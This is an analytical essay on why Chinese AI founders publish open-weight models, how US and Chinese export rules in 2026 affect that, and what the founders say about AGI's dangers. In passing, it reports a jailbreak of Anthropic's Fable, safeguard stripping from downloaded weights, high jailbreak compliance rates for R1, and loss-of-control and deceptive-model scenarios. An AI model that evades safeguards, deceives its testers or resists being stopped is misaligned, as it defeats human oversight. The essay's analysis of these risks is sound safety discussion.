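Liang didn't explain how publishing a model would help DeepSeek reach AGI. The best explanation is probably that open models help DeepSeek keep its researchers, if they want the world to use their work and a stable team is the only thing DeepSeek can't do without. Outside engineers also save DeepSeek some work, as AMD's did. Openness may also reduce hostility from other companies. Liang had reason to think about this, since he told the investors that DeepSeek had harmed many people's interests.

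But publishing also helps DeepSeek's rivals. That is a further advantage if Liang wants AGI built and doesn't mind who builds it. He spoke of "my odds of success", though, so he does seem to care who does. If he wants it to be DeepSeek, he has to weigh how much publishing helps DeepSeek against how much it helps its rivals.

An investor asked whether DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs for customers. Liang said it does, and that DeepSeek wouldn't release an inferior version and keep a better one for itself. This is a stronger commitment than most companies make. Google, for instance, publishes its small Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. Outsiders can partly check Liang's claim by running the weights themselves and comparing the answers with those from the API, though this wouldn't show whether DeepSeek has a stronger model that it hasn't released in any form. Liang was more cautious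 about the future, and said only that the strongest model "may" be open as well.

### Yang's argument from total use

Yang made a more economic case for open models in *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, a China Daily interview given during the same forum in March 2026. He said that if open and closed models become equally capable, open ones could win because more developers, applications and sales channels can use them. He expected closed models to keep part of the market, but said open models might produce more tokens and therefore more economic value. He also suggested that tokens could one day stand in for GDP.

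An open model is quite likely to get more use than an equally good closed one. But the value goes to the whole economy, and Moonshot needs some of it to pay for the next model. Suppose a closed Kimi would process 100 billion tokens a day, all sold by Moonshot. If Moonshot publishes the weights and total use quadruples to 400 billion, but other hosts serve four-fifths of it, Moonshot sells only 80 billion. That is a fifth less than it would sell with a closed model, and it also faces more pressure on its prices.

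If openness multiplies total use by *k* and the lab keeps a share *s* of it, the lab sells more only if *s* × *k* is greater than 1. With a share of one-fifth, total use has to grow more than fivefold. Yang didn't give figures for either, but he said that the eventual bottleneck may be how quickly a company can build "token factories". A lab that expects to own many of these factories can expect a larger share, though that is an optimistic assumption for a company short of chips.

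Yang's other explanations are closer to Liang's early ones. In a People's Daily article edited from an interview, he wrote of an open and collaborative mindset, making AI accessible to the world and a greater Chinese contribution to global innovation. The last of these may partly reflect where the article appeared, since People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper.

### Yan's promise to stay open until AGI

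Yan made the most explicit promise in November 2026, on the British podcast *Invest in Progress*. DoNews' *MiniMax怎样实现AGI* quotes him as saying that MiniMax intends to keep open-sourcing its models until AGI is achieved. His interviewer, Lawrence Burns, manages money for Scottish Mortgage, an investment trust that had bought shares in MiniMax's listing, and wanted to know when the company would make a profit.

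Most of Yan's reasons were practical. MiniMax has about 500 employees, and outside developers can try things it doesn't have time for. Yan said that people had downloaded MiniMax's video model, H3, about 25 million times in the previous month, and that within two weeks of its release there were about 300 open models based on it. The American company fal.ai trained one version further until it could produce five seconds of video in three seconds. Other developers used H3 for live streams that change according to what viewers ask for. MiniMax learns from this what its model can do and what it lacks. Companies and governments can also run the weights on their own machines and keep their data private.

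Yan also said, as a matter of principle, that AGI is too important to belong to any one company, country or organisation, and that the users, developers and researchers who helped it to grow should share in it. This is a better reason for publishing AGI itself than for publishing the models that lead up to it. Yet his promise, read strictly, ends when AGI arrives, which is when it would matter most. He may have meant only that MiniMax will stay open all the way. He considers AGI achieved when AI can develop new theories and new scientific breakthroughs depend mainly on it, so people could argue a lot about the date.

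Yan gave his promise some financial backing that July, when he pledged 5% of his shares to employees and open source and said he would take no salary until AGI, according to *MiniMax raises $2bn as its CEO forgoes pay until AGI* (Dina, 2026). MiniMax was then raising up to $2 billion after an 80% crash, so he also had good reason to impress investors.

MiniMax has kept growing while releasing its models' weights. Its revenue was about $67 million in August 2026, equivalent to more than $800 million a year, compared with an average of less than $20 million a month in the first half of the year. But in that half it made an adjusted net loss of $293 million on revenue of $116.6 million. 杨 (2026) reported in *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI* that Yan plans to make the company profitable by lowering running costs rather than raising prices, though Yan gave no date.

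### The labs that stayed closed or changed course

Moonshot is the clearest example of a lab changing its mind. In an interview in early 2024, when Kimi was among the most popular chatbots in China, Yang said it probably wouldn't make sense for a company with a leading model to publish it, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to. DeepSeek overtook Moonshot a year later. On 11 July 2025, Moonshot released K2, the subject of AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, with open weights. That November, Yang said on Reddit that the company would stick to open source, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

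Baidu also turned to open models, although its founder, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that they were in practice the most expensive to use and would fall further and further behind. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 came out, Baidu announced that it would open its next model, Ernie 4.5, and it published the weights on 30 June. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much openness can help a model spread. Liang relies on Li's earlier point about cost when he says that few others can run DeepSeek's models cheaply, but he uses it to explain why publishing them is safe.

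ByteDance has released the weights of some smaller models, but not those of the flagships that power Doubao, its very popular chatbot. Liang told his investors that he couldn't see what ByteDance gained from keeping the flagships closed. One likely gain is that its cloud business can sell models no other cloud company has. ByteDance also relies less on outside developers to make its models known, because it can promote them in its own apps.

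Alibaba has published hundreds of Qwen models, but in 2025 it kept the largest ones, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed. In November 2026 it did the same with Qwen4-Max. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had presented that model as a rival to the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. The open models bring developers to Qwen, and those who want the strongest version have to buy it from Alibaba. This makes commercial sense, but Liang said DeepSeek would avoid the practice. It also means that Lin's account of Qwen's openness can only partly explain Alibaba's decisions.

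### Do followers gain more from openness than leaders?

Yang's remark in 2024 implies that labs publish their models when they are behind. This is plausible because a little-known lab might get ten times as much use by publishing its weights, so it would double its business even if it kept only a fifth of that use. A company whose chatbot is already used all over the world can't grow tenfold, so it would mostly lose customers to competitors.

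The growth of Chinese models fits this well. The American investor Tunguz reports that their share of global AI use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at the end of 2025. The figures probably come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, so they overstate the share of all AI use, but the increase is still large. Tunguz also notes that the makers of Cursor, an American coding tool, chose Kimi K2.5 when it was eight weeks old and the best American model with open weights was eight months old. They probably would not have built their product on a closed Chinese model that only Moonshot could run.

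But being behind can't be the whole explanation. ByteDance also trails the American labs, yet it keeps its models closed. Meta, which had done more than any other American company for open models, turned to closed development in 2025, when it was behind OpenAI and Google. Both companies can reach an enormous number of people with a model through their own apps. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu can't, so openness does more to help them find users. Baidu fits this pattern less well, because it opened Ernie despite having a famous search engine, though by then its chatbot had lost ground to newer ones.

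There is also some evidence that Chinese labs will keep publishing their weights when they are doing well. DeepSeek continued to do so after R1 made it famous, and Moonshot published the weights of K3 when its valuation was rising fast. Neither Yang's old theory nor the need for publicity fully explains why they did this while leading other Chinese labs. But both were still behind the American labs, and no Chinese founder has yet had to decide whether to publish the best model in the world.

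## How do they defend openness when governments restrict models?

In 2026 the United States and then China moved to control who could use their best AI models. Until then the founders had mostly defended open weights as good culture or good business. That summer Tang Jie began to defend openness on grounds of principle and safety, and in November Yan Junjie made a related argument about who should own AGI.

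### The American order and Tang's reply

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws.

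Tang announced Zhipu's GLM-5.2 almost immediately after the restrictions. "Today, the sudden restriction of certain frontier models is deeply regrettable," he wrote in a post quoted in The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). He objected that users had lost access "for non-technical reasons".

"Certain frontier models" almost certainly refers to Anthropic's. Anthropic said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Tang wrote that GLM-5.2 would become available at 5:21. The match might be a coincidence, since 521 sounds a little like "I love you" in Mandarin and is a popular number online, but it seems more likely that Tang meant it as a jab at Washington.

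Few people in China can have lost official access, because Anthropic already refused to serve the country. Tang's natural audience was developers elsewhere, who had just learned that an American model could disappear overnight. GLM-5.2 went first to subscribers to Zhipu's paid coding plan, with the API due the following week. Forkast dates the later release of the weights, under the MIT licence, to 16 June. The accompanying page promised "technical access without borders".

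### Beijing's talks and Tang's memo

Zhipu soon faced possible restrictions at home. On 8 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials, led by the commerce ministry, had met technology companies over about a month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Two of the three anonymous sources said the limits would cover open models as well as closed ones. Officials hadn't settled the scope, and they might apply any limits only to future models.

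One source said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. By then the US had lifted its controls on Fable, after Anthropic added new safeguards, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

Tang wrote his memo to staff shortly after the Reuters report. Bloomberg saw the memo, and The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* summarises it. Tang said that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and that a select few shouldn't control it. He thought real safety came from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The memo is probably the staff letter that Forkast dates to 11 July, in which Tang also set out a new research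 plan.

Zhipu had taken part in the talks, so Tang almost certainly knew what officials were considering. He took some risk by arguing the other side to his whole staff, because a memo to every employee of a famous listed company is likely to leak. That makes the memo better evidence of what he believes than the June post, which criticised only a foreign government and helped sell a product.

Defending openness may have been less risky for Tang than it looks, because he could say that he agreed with President Xi Jinping, whatever the commerce ministry was planning. On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and urged countries to oppose overstretching the idea of national security. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that analysts took this as a criticism of American export controls.

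### What the October draft would control

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. It would add 40 technologies, including 23 that concern AI. Fourteen of the 40 would be banned from export, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code. The other 26 would need a licence, including AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. The part of the draft that matters most to the founders, covered in DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), would make a lab more likely to need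 a licence if it reached the frontier.

In published answers to reporters, the commerce ministry says restricted technology counts as an export if it moves from inside China to outside. When a programmer in Brazil uses a Chinese model through an API, the weights stay with the developer, who can refuse further requests. If the programmer's employer holds the weights, the developer cannot cut off access.

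| How a restricted model reaches a user abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open release or papers | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud or data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
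| Other local deployment abroad | Export licence needed |

The American order in June stopped foreigners from using an Anthropic service, though the company had never given anyone the weights. Beijing would do almost the opposite, controlling the transfer of weights but leaving the service alone.

The treatment of open releases is odd if the purpose is to stop technology from leaving the country. A lab that publishes its weights makes them available in every country, yet it would get its licence automatically, while a lab that installed the same model for one bank in Singapore would have to apply in the ordinary way. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source. It may also worry less about technology that everyone can have than about technology that goes to a single foreign buyer.

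A lab could avoid the controls by publishing a model's weights, since the controls don't cover public weights. The bank could then presumably download and install the model without a licence. Zhipu's sovereign AI project in Malaysia would face much less trouble with an open GLM than with a closed one. The draft would therefore be hardest on companies that keep their best models closed and want to install them abroad.

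It is still a change for the open labs. The ministry says "automatic" means that an export can go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports it, but the reporting requirement gives officials an obvious point at which to intervene if they change their minds.

### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

The ministries also introduced a temporary rule, effective immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, and they must judge for themselves whether theirs is listed. Exports include licensing Chinese technology for use abroad and any change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control.

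On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval. But the Chinese statement, which 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reprinted, says only that the companies had carried out the registration procedure, and the ministry's answers describe registration as a way to learn what companies want to export. Foreigners were already using both companies' models, so the announcement didn't open a new market to the companies.

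Nobody outside the two companies seems to know exactly what they registered. Neither replied to Reuters at first. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that MiniMax's registration covered "some" recent and forthcoming models. On 20 October, four days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models. That may have been one of the releases the account referred to.

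Yuyuan Tantian chose this example to reassure people who had been asking whether China was abandoning openness. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies could carry on commercialising "as usual". Two quick registrations by famous companies support this, but they don't show how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

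The public comment period closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). As of early December, the ministries don't appear to have issued a final catalogue, so the licensing rules remain a proposal and the temporary registration rule still applies.

The draft is much more favorable to open models than the July talks suggested it might be. The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand, so Tang's arguments may have had some influence. Officials may equally have intended to protect open releases from the start.

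### Should AGI belong to everyone?

Yan says that AGI shouldn't belong to any one company, country or organisation. To argue this, he has to assume that AGI will give its owner a great deal of power over other people, that no owner can be trusted with that much power, and that publishing the weights prevents anyone from having it alone.

The June order is good evidence for the first assumption, even though Fable isn't AGI. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had the model, and they all lost it because of one letter. Anthropic protested that the order was neither transparent nor fair, but it complied. A company in Jakarta with its own copy of GLM-5.2 could keep using it even if Washington or Beijing sent a similar letter.

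The assumption about weights is weaker. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. If each takes one byte, the weights alone fill 744 gigabytes, more than nine Nvidia H100 chips can hold at 80 gigabytes each. Tom's Hardware concludes that the most practical way to use the model is through the API. Anyone without a small data centre therefore depends on a company to host it, though if several companies do, no single one can cut users off.

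Owning a copy also doesn't give anyone a say over the next model. Zhipu decides what GLM learns and whether to publish its successor. If it stopped publishing, the company in Jakarta would be left with an increasingly outdated model. This matters a great deal if AGI arrives through a long series of improvements, as Yang Zhilin and Liang Wenfeng expect, because one lab could then keep the latest version to itself while everyone else had last year's.

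Yan's point about sharing AGI with those who helped it grow is reasonable, but a company could act on it without publishing anything, for example by offering a cheap service or giving away shares. The point supports open weights only if sharing AGI has to include sharing control of it.

### The objection that nobody can recall a model

Tang's argument is about safety, and its strongest part is that many independent people will find more flaws in a system than a small team will. About 100 cybersecurity experts made a related point when they signed an open letter against Washington's restriction. They argued that attackers would get capable models anyway, so the ban mainly hurt defenders. Anthropic's account of the jailbreak partly supports them. The company said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and that defenders used this level of ability every day.

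Critics usually reply that nobody can recall, patch or switch off an open model once people have downloaded it. The Next Web adds that anyone with the weights and a modest budget can strip out the safeguards. Publishing the weights also limits a lab's ability to monitor how people use the model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days and monitors their use so that it can detect attacks and shut them down. Zhipu can do something similar with its API, but not with a copy of GLM-5.2 on somebody else's machine.

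The argument about many eyes comes from open-source software, but flaws in a model can't be fixed the same way. A programmer who finds a bug in open software can usually see the faulty line and send in a correction. A researcher who gets GLM-5.2 to help with a cyberattack has also found a flaw, but there is no faulty line to correct among its 744 billion parameters. Zhipu would have to train the model further and publish a new version, and an attacker would keep the old one. Attackers can keep old versions of software too, but their victims can protect themselves by updating their own copies. Victims of a misused model have to repair whatever it attacks instead.

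Tang seems to use "oversight" to mean that many people can inspect a model, while his critics use it to mean that somebody can stop it. Open weights are better for inspection, but closed models are better for stopping misuse if the company behind them is competent and honest.

How much this matters depends on what the new model adds. If an attacker can already download something nearly as good, publishing GLM-5.2 does little harm. But Forkast described it as the strongest open-weights model in the world when it came out, so it did extend what people could do without anyone watching. Publishing a model also can't be undone, whereas a lab that wrongly keeps one closed can release it a year later, though people miss its benefits in the meantime. This is a good reason to test a model carefully before release, but it is a reason to withhold the model only if the tests show a serious danger or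 can't rule one out.

The Chinese draft fits this objection surprisingly well, since it exempts technology that is already public. The only useful time to control an open model is before its release, when the state would require the lab to report it. But a strong general model may be able to write malicious code, which is on the list of prohibited exports. It is unclear whether officials would treat such a model as a general one with an automatic licence or as a prohibited technology.

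### The value of foreign users

Both founders have a lot to gain from foreign users. Zhipu charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. In one set of tests that Tom's Hardware cites, a task cost an average of $2.40 with GLM-5.2 and $31 with Fable, though Fable sometimes scored higher. On 22 June, ten days after the American order, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42%, taking its value above HK$1 trillion.

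The American restriction that Tang found regrettable was very good for Zhipu, and if he had cared only about money, he would have wanted it to last. A Chinese restriction would have threatened his sales, so he had a financial reason as well as a principled one to oppose it. But he sacrificed nothing by regretting the American order, since his regret was never going to reverse it.

Yan needed good news when he gave his interview. 汤 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈*, reported that MiniMax's shares had fallen 88%, from HK$1,330 to HK$156. According to DoNews, businesses now provide more than 80% of the company's recurring revenue. Foreign businesses are more likely to build on a Chinese model if they believe that neither the company nor the Chinese government can take it away, so a promise to stay open until AGI would appeal to them.

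We can't learn much about the founders' sincerity from hearing them argue for openness while openness benefits them, though their argument may still be right.

### Universal ownership and national strength

Tang has also described his work as a contribution to China, which in practice has fit easily with his saying that AI should be open to everyone. Foreigners use GLM because it is open, and their use makes Zhipu richer and China more influential. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* presents the model as the achievement of a local company.

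American companies make the same combination of claims. In July about 25 of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, signed a letter saying that open models improve security by letting more researchers examine them. They also called open models a foundation for American leadership.

汤 quotes Yan as saying that the American AI industry is building closed systems with huge amounts of capital, while China's is building a collaborative system driven by efficiency. This contrast is too simple, because ByteDance and Alibaba keep their best models closed and Nvidia publishes open ones. It is also slightly awkward for him if AGI shouldn't belong to any country, since it presents sharing as something China does better.

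Liang, Tang and Yan all want to reach the frontier and publish what they build there, but these goals conflict when a government decides that a model is too valuable or too dangerous to share. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China used to rely on imported technology and now exports it as well, so it has to prevent its core technologies from leaking out. By that reasoning, the better the founders' models become, the more reason the Chinese government has to prevent their release.

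### What a founder could do if Beijing closed the door

Government restrictions on open models might resemble a system that Chinese legal experts proposed at a roundtable in May, which was summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a form. More advanced technology would need a security review, and developers either couldn't publish the most sensitive frontier models at all or could offer them only within China.

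The easiest response would be to sell access through an API, if Beijing still let foreigners use one. That would protect much of DeepSeek's income, but not Zhipu's sales of models installed on foreign customers' machines. Either company could keep publishing smaller or older models. The ministry has said it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, so a lab could perhaps release each flagship a year or two late. Students would hardly notice the difference, but it would be hard to describe this as making the frontier open to all.

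Moving abroad looks much less promising. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and the authorities have investigated other start-ups that left. A founder would now have to register the change before transferring a lab to a foreign owner.

A founder who saw a ban coming could also publish early. Neither the government nor the lab could then recall the weights, which would count as public under the draft. But the temporary rule already requires a lab to register before it releases any listed technology. If a founder skipped that step, the founder and staff would still be in China, where the government could punish them.

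## What do they say about the dangers of AGI?

The founders have argued a good deal about who should be allowed to use their models but have said much less about whether AGI itself could harm people. Liang Wenfeng doesn't seem to have mentioned the subject in his longest recorded talk, and Yang Zhilin has raised it mainly to argue that fear shouldn't stop the work. Tang Jie made safety one of Zhipu's main research goals in July 2026. A DeepSeek researcher gave the bluntest warning, which was about jobs.

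People who call AGI dangerous worry about different things. One is misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers. Another is loss of control, in which a model that can improve itself might pursue aims nobody intended and resist attempts to stop it. The technology might also work exactly as its developers hoped and leave most people without a job.

### Liang's silence in front of investors

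ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never come up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026. In the fullest Chinese text of the unconfirmed transcript, on the investment site Gelonghui, neither Liang nor any investor mentions misuse, loss of control or alignment (making a model's aims match what people want). When Liang talks about risk, he means business risk, such as losing his team. He says there is basically no risk that DeepSeek will fail to build AGI if nobody leaves.

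Liang had an obvious occasion to say more about the dangers when he told the investors that a model capable of continual learning could do everything people can do, including develop its own next version. This stage most worries people who fear loss of control, because a fault in one model's aims could pass to its successor while fewer people check the work. Liang brought up the word "singularity" himself, then said it wouldn't really be one. Prophets had long ago predicted a sudden break, but he expected a long, gradual change. That would give people more time to notice that something was wrong, but he also expected AI to speed up AI research, which would give them less. He drew no conclusion about safety from either point.

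The investors didn't press him. They asked whether a model that trains itself could go beyond human knowledge, when recursive improvement would arrive, and whether human taste would still matter once AI could evolve by itself. The Low Down's English selection includes all these questions. Nobody asked who would check such a model or whether anyone could switch it off.

Liang was just as brief about work. He explained why AI can't yet replace an employee by imagining a boss who asks someone to fetch Xiao Wang. Someone who has worked at the company for two months knows who that is, but an AI needs the boss to explain who he is, what his job is, where to find him and what to watch out for. Once AI can spend two months learning on the job as a new employee does, Liang said, it could replace people everywhere. He didn't say what those people would do instead, though he expected robots to help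 with housework and care for the old.

He came closest to discussing a danger when he talked about monopoly. He thought AI might eventually account for a tenth of GDP, and that any company that tried to keep all of that for itself would lose to a rival content with less. This is mildly reassuring about prices, but not much about power. If one lab had the only model that could improve itself, a competitor couldn't catch up just by accepting a lower profit.

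The transcript may be missing some of the conversation. It has roughly 30,000 characters, and Mandarin speakers usually say at least 200 a minute, so it covers about two and a half hours of a meeting that lasted almost four. Breaks and pauses could account for the difference. Liang also said he had gone over most of a list of written questions, so someone may have asked about danger without getting an answer.

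A founder raising 50 billion yuan also has little reason to volunteer that his product might be a catastrophe, so Liang's silence about the dangers is poor evidence of what he thinks about in private. It is better evidence about DeepSeek's plans, because he explained the steps in its roadmap to AGI and his reasons for their order, and neither included safety.

### Chen Deli's warning about jobs

Six months earlier, Liang's colleague Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, had been much gloomier in public. He spoke on 7 November 2025 at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where he appeared with the chief executives of five other companies. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK reported his remarks in *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), and a Reuters report confirms them.

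When asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open models would help AI progress, Chen said that AI could be a great help to people in the short term. In five to ten years, he said, it might be good enough to take over some of their work and threaten their jobs, and in ten to twenty it could take over the rest. Society would then face a "massive challenge", and technology companies would have to act as its "defender". "I'm extremely positive about the technology," he said, "but I view the impact it could have on society negatively."

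These two attitudes go together. Chen is worried because he expects the technology to work. His reported remarks don't show whether he also fears loss of control, which would mean the technology had not worked as intended. His reasoning closely fits Liang's account of the AI employee, but Chen also asked what would happen to human employees.

According to DIGITIMES, he wanted companies to say openly which professions were likely to disappear. Such a list would be useful to a student choosing between accountancy and nursing. But a lab knows more about what its model can do than about which employers will use it, so its list could easily be wrong. The list would also do little to protect workers, because a company that publishes its weights can't slow down the employers who download them, and DeepSeek can't retrain or support the people they dismiss.

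It is hard to tell how far Chen was speaking for DeepSeek. The company had made only one other public appearance since January, so it presumably chose its speaker with some care. But Chen presented the pessimism as his own view, and Liang didn't repeat it to the investors.

### Zhang Bo on machines as subjects

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who doesn't run a lab, gave the broadest discussion of danger at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. In the closing talk, he said people want AI to take on increasingly complex tasks but fear that it may surpass them and become a new "subject", meaning roughly something that acts on its own account and isn't only a tool. He said humanity has been the only subject until now, and even that has been difficult to manage because people want different things.

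In ChinaTalk's translation, Zhang divides future subjects into three levels. A machine at the lowest level can act, as today's agents do, and he welcomes this. At the next level it could also bear responsibility, which he thinks is technically very hard. If an agent deletes a customer's records today, it can't pay compensation or lose its licence, so a person or company has to answer for it. At the highest level a machine would have experiences and be conscious, which he says is what people fear most. He told the company leaders they might not need to think that far ahead.

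He said they did need to think about alignment and governance, but he doubted that machines should align with humans at all, because people are greedy and deceptive and machines originally were neither. This is a good objection if alignment means making machines resemble us, but researchers usually mean something closer to getting a model to do what people intend, which doesn't require it to share their vices. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains plenty of greed and deception, before anybody tries to align them.

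Zhang thought it more important to govern researchers and users than machines. That puts responsibility on the people in his audience, and he said entrepreneurs should accept it. It also treats human conduct as the main danger. If a model could deceive the researchers testing it, governing the researchers would only partly address the danger.

Defending AGI to the same audience, Yang had said that fear must not halt progress. Moonshot needs a more detailed answer to decide whether to release a particular model. It probably shouldn't hold a model back over a vague fear, but it probably should if a test shows that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Yang didn't say what evidence would persuade him to stop.

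Tang is interested in machine self-awareness, which is close to what Zhang said people fear most. Part of what Tang means by it is that a machine should explain why it produced something and what its goals were, and this is useful for safety. If the explanation is accurate, people can catch a bad goal early. But a model may give a false explanation, by mistake or because it has learned that people prefer it, so people also need a way to check what it says.

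### Tang's plan for safety research

Six months later Tang made this kind of checking part of Zhipu's plans. In the July letter to staff in which he told them to put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns, he set out what he called the "Touch High" plan. It has four priorities:

- long tasks, such as large engineering projects
- groups of agents that debate, review each other's code and allocate resources
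- models that train themselves entirely, by having AI systems play against each other
- safety governance

TechNode, which relied on the Chinese outlet LatePost, translates the last of these as "extreme safety governance", while The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, translates it as "ultimate security governance". The difference probably comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which can mean both safety and security. Security might mean only protection against hackers, but Tang also named mechanistic interpretability as a major direction for safety research, which suggests he is concerned with how models themselves behave.

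Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a model reaches its answers from the calculations inside it. They might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model is about to deceive a user, then suppress the pattern and see whether the deception stops. If it does, they have learned something that the model's own explanation might have left out. The method still works only for parts of a large model's behaviour.

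The Standard reports that Tang wants safety constraints to grow with the model's capabilities. This fits his other priorities, which would make models harder to supervise. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but nobody can read everything a hundred agents say to each other during a month-long project. Self-training adds to the problem because people would no longer choose the examples the model learns from. So Tang wants to strengthen the controls while removing much of the human supervision that now serves as one.

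Tang's commitment to open weights helps with half of this, because anyone can study the inner workings of GLM. But if people can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model, as The Next Web pointed out, those safeguards don't usefully grow with its capabilities. Tang would need constraints that people who download the model can't remove, and nobody has a reliable way to build those.

Tang's tone is also hard to reconcile with his safety goal. He wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure," but a lab that takes safety constraints seriously has to be willing to stop short of it, at least for a while, if the constraints aren't ready.

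### What the labs have promised and published

In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the text that the British government published, each signatory must decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it will keep its models below that level. By signing, Zhipu agreed in principle not to develop or deploy a model if it can't do so.

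The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu missed the deadline. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind in 2025, none of them Chinese. Several Western signatories hadn't published one either, but outsiders can't tell whether a lab has crossed its limits until it says what they are.

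DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They agreed to test their models for safety, protect data, be more transparent and support research on the safety of advanced systems. These commitments overlap a good deal with the ones made in Seoul but are less demanding, because they don't require a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop.

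DeepSeek's most informative safety document is part of its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The researchers judged the model's own safety to be moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They said DeepSeek's service was safer than the bare model because an extra filter passes conversations containing risky keywords to another model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. They acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning could make the plans more workable.

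This is a fairly candid and quite precise account of an open model's weakness, since anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested downloaded DeepSeek models that same month. It reported that, under a common jailbreaking technique, an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The department has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but its result is roughly what one would expect from DeepSeek's own description. Both sets of tests are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released much stronger models since.

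Lin Junyang mentioned safety measures only in passing at AGI-Next, when he listed guardrails among the services Qwen offers. Guardrails are models that screen another model's inputs and outputs. They are useful to a bank setting up a chatbot, but listing them doesn't show what Lin thinks Alibaba should do if a future Qwen turned out to be dangerous.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot is the clearest case of a founder's lab giving up some capability for safety. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

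The method suits open weights better than refusal training does. If a model never learned a technique, people who have the weights must teach it to the model, which takes more skill and data than removing a refusal. Some will manage it, but others will give up.

The measure doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, scoring 81% compared with 33%. Moonshot probably can't avoid this altogether, because finding a flaw to fix it takes most of the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, and its customers want a model that is good with code.

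Moonshot may also have been thinking about Beijing's proposed ban on exporting AI that generates malicious code. It released the model on 23 October, a week after the draft appeared. That is too little time to retrain a model of this size, but Moonshot may have heard about the draft earlier, during the ministry's consultations. Even if the proposed ban was part of the reason, Moonshot accepted a lower score and disclosed it, which is better evidence of how it handles risk than Yang's remark about fear.

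### Why they say so little

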